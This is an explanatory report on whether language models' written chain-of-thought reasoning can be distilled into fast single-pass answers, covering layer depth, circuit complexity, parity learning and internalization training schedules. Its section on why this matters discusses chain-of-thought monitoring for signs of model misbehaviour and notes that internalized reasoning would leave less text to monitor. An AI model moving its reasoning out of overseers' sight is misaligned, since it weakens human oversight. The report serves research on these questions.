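# Whether Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Can Be Distilled into Fast, Implicit Answers

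## What does it mean to turn written reasoning into a fast answer?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. It contains intermediate results and sometimes corrections. Models solve many problems more reliably when they write this text first, but writing it is slow because a model produces text one piece at a time. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to train the steps into the model so that it reaches the same answer without writing them. How far this can go depends on what the written steps do for the model, which in turn depends on how the model computes.

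### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes the vector at one position with information from earlier positions, then transforms the result. The vector that leaves the top layer is the hidden state. The model uses it to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of models trained on chess, describes this last step as a collapse from a wide vector to a single word.

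A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one new token. To write a sentence, the model adds each new token to the text and runs again until the sentence is complete. The developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96, and Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model with public weights, has 94. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) mention GPT-3's layer count when they ask why a model could not do its reasoning within that many layers.

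A model uses the same number of layers for every token, whether it is the word "of" or the first digit of a difficult product. If it must answer in one pass, it cannot use more computation on a harder problem. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this was probably why the models of the time failed at long addition and could not predict what a short program would print, even though they wrote fluent prose and working code.

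### What the written steps add

A model that answers 47 × 36 at once has to start with the digits of 1692. The leading 1 is easy because a rough estimate (50 × 36 = 1800) already gives it. The 9 is harder because in long multiplication it is the sum of an 8 and a 1, and the 8 is the last digit of 4 × 6 plus a carry of 4 from the column before. The model's layers must compute all of that, or get the digit some other way, before the model outputs the 9.

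With written steps, a model can compute 47 × 36 by writing 47 × 6 = 282, then 47 × 30 = 1410, then the sum. It can also split each step further. For 47 × 6, it can multiply 7 × 6 to get 42, write the 2 and carry the 4, then multiply 4 × 6 to get 24 and add the 4 to get 28. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication into pieces of about this size: multiplying single digits, adding a carry, picking one digit out of a number, and placing one digit to the left of another. Each piece is small enough for a model to learn separately.

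Small models can make many errors when they answer without writing out the steps. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. Each prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the output was limited to ten tokens. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right. Wrong answers were usually close. On the full set of problems, which ran up to three digits by four, the wrong answers of another model, Qwen3.5-2B, missed by 1.1% on average, and accuracy fell at nearly every problem size as the number of carries rose. The model seems to get the rough size of the product right but lose track of the carries.

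Some larger models can multiply four-digit numbers accurately without writing out any steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested thirteen larger models on such products, after ten solved examples and with no written steps. GPT-5.2 got 33.2% right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%. The researchers could not control how each provider ran its model, and they advise against reading the scores as a ranking, but differences in how the models were run are unlikely to explain a gap of 65 points on their own. Whether multiplication needs a chain of thought therefore depends on the model and the size of the numbers.

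When a model does need the steps, writing them out helps in two ways. Each written token adds a forward pass, so the model can do more computation on a harder problem by writing more. The text also stores intermediate results. Once 282 is written down, later passes can read it, and the layers no longer have to hold it while they work on 1410. Nye and colleagues identified both advantages, and added that writing a value down turns an imprecise internal state into a definite digit, which should keep small errors from growing. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. The models trained without written steps failed completely on the longer sums, while those that wrote out the carries improved with model size.

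The storage matters more than it may seem, because of the direction in which information travels. Within a pass, results move only upward. If layer 80 works out a carry, layer 10 cannot use it, unless the model writes the carry as a token and so brings it in again at the bottom of the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory, and argue that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it. (The length of such a series is its serial depth.)

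Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, found that a model can use some of the values it writes as working memory and ignore others. They trained a small model to multiply with written steps, then altered single values in its working. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was computing 8493 × 7. The model used the false carry, as a program uses whatever value a variable holds, and answered 59471 instead of 59451. But when a step multiplied a number by 1, the model often copied the number directly and ignored the altered digit.

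The terminology is a little inconsistent. Nye and colleagues called their written steps a scratchpad. The phrase "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which used a prompt to elicit the steps. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still distinguishes the two, reserving "scratchpad" for text that a model uses to store information and refers back to. Deng and colleagues use "chain of thought" for both, which is more convenient.

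### Practice, automatic skill and the limits of the comparison

Researchers who try to compress a chain of thought often point out that people also begin with slow steps and end with fast answers. Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2, terms that Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made widely known. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to language models and defines them precisely. A model works as System 1 when it produces its response directly from the input, and as System 2 when it generates any intermediate tokens first, including when it searches among several attempts or answers a series of prompts. The paper's human example is driving to a new job, which takes planning on the first morning and hardly any thought after some months.

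To explain that change, the psychologist John Anderson (1985) argued that people new to a field apply general problem-solving methods to the facts they have about it, and from their first solutions compile production rules, which are if-then instructions. One rule for multiplication might be "if the product of two digits is more than nine, write the last digit and carry the other." Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe how a learner starts with a worked solution, from a textbook or from memory, and adapts it to the new problem by analogy. With repeated practice, the learner develops a general rule and stops going back to the example. In Anderson's terms, the knowledge has changed from declarative (facts one can state) to procedural (things one can do).

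Deng and colleagues credit a later paper by Anderson, and Kahneman's book, with inspiring their attempt to "compile" written reasoning into a model that gives only the answer. Yu and colleagues also use the word "compile."

The comparison describes the aim well but is a weak reason to expect success, because a model differs from a practised person in relevant ways. A model uses the same forward pass to produce a written step as to produce a direct answer, so its System 2 is its System 1 run many times, with each output added to the text. A person multiplying silently can take ten seconds or two minutes, while a model that may not produce extra tokens has only its fixed stack of layers. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suggest that reasoning without written steps "arguably resembles how humans think silently", but the resemblance fails because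 the model can't take extra time. Even Anderson's practised learner still applies one rule after another, though the rules are fewer and larger.

A model can work through the same sum ten thousand times without getting faster, because its weights change only when someone trains it on selected data. Training also has limits, as practice does in people. Yu and colleagues found that their training did not work well for complex mathematical reasoning, and noted that humans also cannot do some tasks without deliberate thought.

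### Which steps disappear, and which only change form

Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs or internal states of a slower or larger process. Usually a small model, the student, learns to imitate a large one, the teacher. In many projects that distil reasoning, the student learns to write out the kind of working that the teacher writes, so it needs less compute to run but still writes every step. This report is about distillation that removes the steps, which is more precisely called internalization. The teacher and student can be the same model. Yu and colleagues had one model answer questions with intermediate text, discarded the text, and trained the same model to give the answers alone.

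Deng and colleagues put the difference in terms of probability. Let x be the problem (47 × 36), z the written steps (282 + 1410) and y the answer (1692). A model that reasons in writing first produces z from x, and then y from both:

P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

A model that answers directly has to learn P(y | x), the probability of answer y given problem x, without intermediate steps. A model that uses chain-of-thought writes out steps z before it answers. Internalization combines features of both: the steps are available during training, but on a new problem some internal state has to take their place.

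Work on faster reasoning pursues three goals that are easy to mix up. For the same multiplication they look like this:

| Goal | What the model puts out | Where the partial products are |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tokens | 1692 | Inside the layers, if the model computes them at all |
| Extra tokens without words | . . . . . . 1692 | In the vectors at the extra positions, if anywhere |
| A shorter chain | 282 + 1410 = 1692 | In the text |

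Answering with no extra tokens is the strictest of these, and Deng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both aimed for it. Even then, a model may use more than one forward pass, because it runs one for each token of the answer. Bolton and colleagues point out that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 puts up to three digits in a token, so a Qwen model uses more passes than Llama 3 to produce the same four-digit answer.

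Tokens without words give the model extra positions to compute in but give a human reader nothing to read. They may be filler tokens, such as a row of dots, or the special pause tokens that *Thinking Without Words* (2026) lists among the ways to expand a model's computation. Baherwani and colleagues use the same fixed sequence for every question, so the filler cannot carry any information about the problem. With a continuous thought, the model instead feeds its hidden state back as the next input without converting it into a word. This is slower, because the model must compute continuous thoughts one at a time, whereas it can process a ready-made row of dots all at once. Li and colleagues classify direct answers, pause tokens and continuous thoughts as "implicit reasoning", which is defensible, since none of them shows the steps. But a model's success with dots or vectors is not evidence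 that it could succeed without the extra positions.

A shorter chain keeps the steps and removes unnecessary words. Zhu and colleagues deleted everything except numbers and symbols from their model's working, and after training on the shortened version, the model multiplied about as well as before. It had considerably less to write, but the result also confirms how much it relied on the numbers, which it still wrote out.

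### Why it matters

The plainest reason to remove written reasoning steps is that they make answers slower and more expensive. In the data of Deng and colleagues, a five-digit multiplication took a median of 75 tokens of working for an 11-token answer, and writing the working cut a small model to 14% of its direct-answer speed. The reasoning models in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. But being able to read the working is also valuable. Korbak and colleagues, from several AI companies, safety institutes and universities, want developers to monitor chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They concede that the text is an incomplete record of what the model computes. Their case depends on tasks too hard for a model to finish without writing down its reasoning,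 and they acknowledge that there will be fewer such tasks as models learn to do more in their activations. Successful internalization would therefore make models cheaper and faster to run, but leave less written reasoning to monitor.

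## Can a fixed number of layers carry out a long chain of steps?

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers. When it answers without writing out any reasoning first, each layer can use what the layers below it have computed, so a chain of dependent steps can run through at most 80 layers. If the model writes 500 tokens first, each token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so the longest chain can run through about 500 × 80 = 40,000 layers. In general, a model with L layers has a maximum serial depth of about L in one pass and about T × L if it writes T tokens. A model that has learned to leave out those 500 tokens has to reach the same answer with 1/500 of the depth.

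A chain of thought probably uses only part of the extra depth. Many of its tokens are just wording, like those that Zhu and colleagues deleted. Each token also carries little information, because a model that picks from 150,000 possible tokens passes on about 17 bits with each choice. A long question adds no depth, because the model processes the question's tokens in parallel and information can reach a later position only by going up a layer. Even after a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the limit for an immediate answer is still 80.

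### How deep is a single pass?

Korbak and colleagues use this limit of the transformer (the layered design described above, which nearly all leading models use) to argue that long enough reasoning must pass through the text. They distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing from tasks where it only tends to write, and the argument from depth covers only the tasks that need writing. They also concede that a model could in principle use its tokens with meanings that people cannot decode. They do not specify how long reasoning must be before it has to pass through the text.

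In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) estimate how many operations a model can perform in sequence between two points that a person can read. They treat the model as a circuit, a network of very simple operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path between those points, which are tokens in an ordinary transformer. A single layer contains many operations in sequence, because adding up a long list of numbers two at a time takes several rounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated depths from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, at the maximum text length. These are upper bounds, since some shallower circuit might compute the same function and nobody can search through all of them.

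Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the result is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 80 operations, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Most of the 86 operations in each layer go toward adding up long lists, and each is much smaller than a step of reasoning, so 6,880 operations amount to far fewer steps of an argument.

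Depth has grown slowly. Among open-weight models that write out their reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000 on their measure. Companies disclose less about their closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that training a model to do several written steps in one pass adds no depth. Internalization therefore has to fit the computation into the existing layers.

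A limit on depth rules out little without a limit on size, because a table of all the answers needs hardly any depth. A small model could store all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, but no model could store the roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ products of two ten-digit numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring that the circuit's size grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Sheffield and colleagues set a fixed cap of 10²⁶ operations.

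### What theorists have proved

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they need. Researchers use it to study which problems a model with a fixed number of layers could solve for inputs of every length if its weights were perfect, rather than to count the operations in a particular model.

The central class of problems is TC0, which contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. Constant depth means the longest path through the circuit has the same length for ten input symbols as for a million. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 when at least a set number of them are 1.

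A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in earlier work and start from it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The result assumes logarithmic precision, meaning that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the model has a number of bits proportional to log n, just enough to represent a position in the text. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is not far from the 16 bits that many real models use.

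Writing out steps lets the model exceed this limit, but only if it writes enough of them. Two classes of problems help show how what the model can solve grows with the number of steps. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time, as a person can follow a ball under shuffled cups by remembering only its current position. P is the much larger class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in at most some fixed power of n steps.

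| Tokens written before the answer | If n = 1,000 | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | Every regular language, among other problems |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the last two rows by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by generating one token per step. The model can reconstruct the machine's current state and memory from these tokens. The proof requires a small change to how each layer usually rescales its input. They remark that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

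Other researchers reached similar results by different methods. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations by writing out the derivation, whereas a model of fixed depth that answers directly would have to grow faster than any power of the input length. The paper also proved that written steps let a model carry out dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that T written tokens are enough for any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, because the model can write down the value of each gate in turn. In the paper's tests, writing the steps helped shallow models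 most, on tasks such as composing permutations (rearrangements of a fixed set of objects).

### Which results depend on unproved conjectures

Fixed-depth transformers certainly lie inside TC0, but which problems lie outside it is much less certain. Tracking five cups through any number of shuffles is in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows with log n. NC1 contains TC0, and nearly everyone in the field believes it is larger, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were equal, constant-depth circuits could track the cups. Feng and colleagues' negative results depend on TC0 and NC1 being different, as does Merrill and Sabharwal's claim that a linear number of written steps adds power. Other claims depend on TC0 being different from a larger class, such as P.

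AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not this one. In August, the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still described the larger classes only as "believed to be significantly more powerful" than TC0. In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Lance Fortnow lists the theory results that OpenAI released in October, and none separates TC0 from NC1. One of them proves that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but that shows some classes are equal, and proving the conjectures here requires showing that classes differ.

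The nearest result came in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, with circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of applying AND, OR and NOT. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow explains that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proofs don't separate any ordinary classes or provide a technique for doing so.

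In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. A week earlier, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had taken the opposite view in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). OpenAI had just proved lower bounds on the work needed for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, and Aaronson wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1, because both classes lie inside P.

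A few limits can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Li, Liu and colleagues show that if a model's numbers have a constant number of bits, a model that answers directly can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the threshold gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, which a model can do if it writes a running tally.

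*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions, which means looking up a value in one table and then using it to look up another in a second table. The result applies only when the tables have more entries than the layer has parameters. The paper notes that real models often fail on far smaller tables, which the theorem does not explain.

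Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, again without relying on a conjecture. Their task is a chain of L lookups, and the prompt lists the tables in an unhelpful order, with the one needed last at the front. Each position can draw only on earlier positions, so when the model processes a table needed later in the chain, it does not yet have the result of the earlier lookup. They proved that a model with L layers fails unless its vectors are very long, but that adding one layer or writing out the intermediate values makes the task manageable.

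This is the closest theorists have come to proving the simple argument from depth, in which each lookup takes one layer. But the proof needs enormous tables. For a model with L layers, one of the numbers that set their size is at least 8^(2L²). With 80 layers that is 8^12,800, so the prompt would have to be more than 10^11,000 tokens long. The theorem therefore doesn't limit what an 80-layer model can do with any prompt a person could give it.

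### Many long chains can be regrouped

The calculation at the start of this section counted the steps in the order a person would write them, but a model does not have to follow that order. For example, if three cups start in the order ABC, we can name each shuffle by the order it would produce from ABC. BAC swaps the first two cups and ACB swaps the last two, so BAC followed by ACB leaves the cups as BCA.

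Now take eight shuffles in a row. Someone who combines them from left to right needs seven steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. But it is also possible to combine neighbouring pairs, all at the same time, and then pair up the results:

| Round | Shuffles left |
|---|---|
| Start | BAC, ACB, BCA, BAC, ACB, CAB, CBA, ACB |
| 1 | BCA, CBA, BAC, CAB |
| 2 | ACB, CBA |
| 3 | BCA |

The answer and the amount of work are the same, with four combinations in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, but the wait is shorter. A thousand shuffles would take 999 steps from left to right but only ten rounds in pairs, and a million would take twenty rounds.

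Regrouping works here because shuffles are associative, which means that grouping them differently doesn't change the result as long as they stay in the same order. Two shuffles combined also make another shuffle, which takes no more room to store. The carries in an addition problem have the same properties. A column produces a carry if its digits add up to ten or more, passes one along if they add up to nine, and stops one otherwise. Two neighbouring columns together also do one of these three things, so a model could work out a carry across a thousand columns in about ten rounds.

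Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, for any regular language, one can build a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers that recognizes all strings of length up to n. Strings of eight symbols take 17 layers, and strings of about a thousand take 45. A model with 32 layers can therefore handle 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can handle about 262,000, compared with 80 if each layer carried out one step. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it doesn't round log₂ n up.)

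They also showed that logarithmic depth is enough to tell whether two points in a network are connected. The task looks serial because a person would follow the links one at a time. Their transformer first marks every pair of points joined by a single link. In the next round, if it has marked the pairs (A, B) and (B, C), it also marks (A, C), which covers routes of up to two links. Repeating this step covers routes of up to four links, then eight, and so on. For a network of n points, this takes about log₂ n rounds and 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers in all.

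In theory, 80 layers could handle a network of two billion points. But the construction also needs n³ filler tokens, because it uses a separate position for every combination of start, middle and end. A network of 100 points already requires a million tokens, and two billion points would require about 10²⁸, so the limit is the number of tokens rather than the number of layers. The filler tokens contain no written reasoning, but the model still needs extra tokens to answer, which is what matters for internalization.

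Merrill and Sabharwal tested the prediction about depth by training models with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects, with a pass mark of 95% accuracy. They used five objects because constant-depth circuits suffice for three or four, so the conjectured difficulty begins at five. The longest sequence a model could handle grew with depth roughly as they had predicted, and each doubling of the length required about 4.8 more layers. On the line they fitted, 6 layers are enough for about 23 permutations and 24 layers for about 310. Doubling the width helped far less, adding only about seven permutations. Training provided the correct running result at every position, which is considerably more help than a final answer alone would give.

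Regrouping has limits too. Suppose the input describes a circuit of logic gates and the task is to work out its output. Combining two layers of gates does not give another simple layer, and a summary of many layers can grow as large as a table of every possible input. Theorists believe, though this is also unproved, that problems like this one have no fast parallel solution. If they are right, a depth that grows with log n, or even a power of log n, will not be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a form of planning under uncertainty as another example, and suggest that a shallow network would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

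It can be hard to tell whether a problem is really serial. Bipartite matching, for example, is the task of pairing off the members of two groups when each person accepts only some partners. Since the 1980s, researchers had known fast parallel methods that relied on random choices, but none that worked without them. As Aaronson reports in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026), five researchers found one in June 2026. Such a method still needs a depth that grows with the input, so the result does not show that a fixed number of layers can solve the problem.

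### What the theorems imply for problems of ordinary length

The theorems settle little about everyday tasks, as multiplication shows. Multiplication is in TC0, so no result described here rules out a fixed-depth transformer that multiplies numbers of any length in one pass. Yet when Bolton and colleagues tested Gemma 4 E2B, it got most two-digit products wrong. A lack of depth in the theorists' sense cannot explain these errors. More likely, training did not produce the weights needed to multiply correctly.

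The theorems also concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, and the length at which a given model must fail depends on constants that can be very small or extremely large. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a logarithmic number of written tokens adds nothing beyond TC0, because there are only polynomially many chains of that length and a shallow circuit could examine all of them at once. For an input of 1,000 tokens, such a chain has about ten tokens, and a vocabulary of 150,000 allows more than 10⁵¹ different chains. No real model could check them all, so writing ten tokens may help it a great deal.

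For a problem of ordinary length, the more useful questions are how many sequential steps remain after all possible regrouping and how many layers each one needs. Suppose a 500-token solution contains 30 results, each of which depends on the one before. If an 80-layer model must work them out in order, it has fewer than three layers for each, which is probably too few for anything but the simplest step. If the steps can be combined the way shuffles can, five rounds are enough, and each can use 16 layers. The same solution could therefore be impossible to compress or fairly easy, depending on the structure of the problem, and its length in tokens doesn't show which. Even where regrouping makes a solution possible, the proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

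## Can training find the hidden steps by itself?

Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program uses a batch of examples to compute the gradient, which measures how a slight increase in each weight would change the model's error. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. This works well when a model that has learned part of the solution makes fewer mistakes than one that has learned none of it. On some multi-step problems, a partial solution does not reduce mistakes, and training on questions and final answers can then fail even though the right weights exist and the model has enough layers to carry out the solution.

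### Why a partial solution to parity looks like none

Theorists usually study this question with the parity problem. Given a row of n random bits, the model must predict whether the number of 1s in a fixed, secret set of k positions is odd or even. It trains on many rows labeled with the right answers, but nothing in the data marks which positions matter.

Suppose k = 3, and call the secret bits a, b and c:

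| a and b | Answer if c = 0 | Answer if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | even | odd |
| 0, 1 | odd | even |
| 1, 0 | odd | even |
| 1, 1 | even | odd |

A model that uses only a does no better than chance. Of the four cases with a = 1, two are even and two are odd, and the same is true for a = 0. Adding b doesn't help, because every line of the table has one "even" and one "odd". The model needs all three bits to do better than chance, and then it is right every time. Until it uses all three, relying slightly more on a relevant bit lowers the error no more than relying on an irrelevant one.

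With three secret bits among 30, a program could simply try all 4,060 possible sets. But there are about 145 million ways to choose 16 bits among 30, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 among 64. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on a 2017 theorem that shows how this affects the gradient. Let N be the number of possible sets, and let G be a limit on how strongly the model's output responds to its weights. The gradient for one secret set then differs from the average over all sets by a squared distance of at most

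G² / N

on average. When N is 1.8 × 10¹⁸, the gradient is almost the same whichever set is correct, and a tiny error in computing it hides the difference. The 2017 theorem assumes unlimited data. Kim and Suzuki proved a similar but weaker limit for a finite number of examples.

A lack of layers can't explain the difficulty. Parities combine in pairs, as shuffles do, so 16 secret bits need only four rounds. Parity isn't hard in itself either, since Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the secret positions from a number of examples roughly proportional to n. The impossibility results cover only methods that work from averaged gradients with small errors, and they assume that the errors take the least helpful form. Other researchers have shown that gradient training can learn parity if the network starts from specially designed weights, but developers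 normally start from random ones.

### What changes when the training data includes the steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave the first proof that intermediate results can make such a problem learnable, in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They arranged the secret bits in a tree. The lowest level has the parities of pairs of bits, the next level combines those results in pairs, and so on up to the answer. For 16 secret bits this gives 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 results, and the model trains to produce each in turn. Each result depends on only two earlier values, so the model never has to discover a larger combination at once.

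During training, teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier results, even where its own predictions were wrong. At test time the model uses its own results, but the errors add up slowly. If it gets each of the 15 results wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

The proof concerns a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, but it covers far more than parity. Every problem in P has a circuit of polynomial size, and Wies and colleagues showed that a network can learn any such problem efficiently if the training data includes the value of every gate. Without those values, some problems in P can't be learned efficiently by any method, with or without gradients, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. For example, a good cipher is quick to compute with the key, but examples of its output don't help anyone imitate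 it.

They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018. The transformer had learned nothing about parity on 32-bit inputs after more than two million training steps on answers alone. It learned the task easily when the training data included the intermediate results.

Kim and Suzuki extended the theory to a transformer with a single layer that runs repeatedly on its own output. They proved that, with teacher forcing and somewhat more than n² examples, a single update of the weights is enough to learn any parity. (Theorists call the number of examples that a method needs its sample complexity.) They then ran a more realistic experiment with 64-bit inputs, 32 secret bits and 100,000 examples:

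| What the training program checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the final answer | No progress |
| Every step, with the model building on its own earlier results | Steps improved, final answer did not |
| Every step, with correct earlier results supplied | Solved |
| Every step, with later steps blocked until earlier ones worked | Solved |

The model in the top row ran 31 times before answering, which gave it enough serial depth to compute all 31 results in the tree, but it still failed. Using a model with several layers didn't help either. A chain of thought in the training data therefore does more than provide extra computation, because it also supplies a target for each small part of the problem.

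### Learning the steps first and hiding them later

In 2026, theorists proved that a transformer can keep this benefit after the steps are gone. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, analysed a training schedule that they call Log-ICoT, where ICoT stands for implicit chain of thought. It hides the tree of results one level at a time, starting at the bottom. With 16 secret bits, it has four stages:

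| Stage | Results hidden | What the next layer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8 parities of two bits |
| 2 | 8 | 4 parities of four bits |
| 3 | 12 | 2 parities of eight bits |
| 4 | 14 | The answer |

By the time the eight lowest results disappear, layer 1 can compute them. Layer 2 only has to learn which two of them to combine, and the same happens at each later stage. An earlier schedule, tried on real language models, removes the steps one by one and would need 15 stages here.

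Huang and colleagues proved that log₂ k layers are enough, with one weight update and somewhat more than n² new examples per stage. They trained a four-layer model on a problem with 16 secret bits among 30, using 500 updates per stage. Its error jumped each time a level disappeared, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. By the end, it answered every test question correctly.

The proof relies on a model with much of the calculation built in. Training changes only the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The researchers supplied the function that turns two values into their parity and fixed in advance which layer handles which level. Training therefore has to find the secret bits, but not how to organize the calculation. The model also computes each hidden result in a blank position reserved for it, so although it answers in a single pass, it doesn't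 meet the strictest goal of using no extra tokens. Huang and colleagues point out that ordinary reasoning has no ready-made tree, so anyone using the schedule on a large language model would need another way to divide the steps into stages.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, reach a gloomier conclusion. They analyse a one-layer model whose hidden steps receive no supervision. Their central quantity is the order of a dependency, meaning the number r of inputs that jointly determine a result when no smaller group of them gives any hint. The parity of three bits has order 3. If the model has to choose among m earlier positions, the useful part of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/mʳ, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as

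m^(2(r − 1))

Hiding the lowest level of the tree raises the order of the next results from 2 to 4, because each now depends directly on four bits. With 30 positions, the formula's value rises from 30² = 900 to 30⁶ = 729 million, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Hiding a second level raises the order to 8.

In an experiment on 16-bit parity, Li and colleagues replaced each hidden level of the tree with one blank token. As they hid more levels, the training needed to reach 100% accuracy rose to 314,000 steps. They then added another training target, which required a small classifier to recover the hidden results from the model's internal state at the blank token. With this target, training never took more than 33,400 steps. The target also helped on logic puzzles written in ordinary sentences. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 95% right with the target and 78% without it,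 compared with 100% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

The two papers' theorems don't conflict, although the papers seem to disagree about whether internalization is efficient. In Li and colleagues' theorem, a single layer has to skip steps it never learned. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, each level has its own layer, which learns its part while the results below it are either visible or already computed. Both papers suggest that a model can learn hidden steps with a reasonable amount of training if they are supervised at some point, and that the amount needed rises steeply if they never are. Neither paper proves anything about a full-size language model, and the 314,000-step run did eventually succeed.

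### Facts that rarely appear together

Parity is an extreme case, because knowing part of the solution gives no hint of the answer. For everyday questions, a partial solution usually does help, but a model may fail to answer them directly for another reason. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue that written steps help because training data is local, meaning that it covers facts that are close to each other and rarely connects distant ones. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the capital's weather. A model that writes "Paris" first can use two connections it has seen many times.

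In terms of probability, suppose A affects B and B affects C, and the training data shows A with B and B with C but never A with C. A model can still work out the probability of C given A by going through every possible value of B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a chain of this kind, going through the middle variable gives a more accurate estimate on average than answering directly. Their proof assumes that training also pulls the model slightly toward treating all answers as equally likely. A and C never appear together, so nothing opposes that pull, and if C is a yes-or-no variable, the direct estimate is 50% whatever the true probability is. The estimate through B is a weighted average of the true probability and 50%. If the true probability is 90% and has a weight of 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

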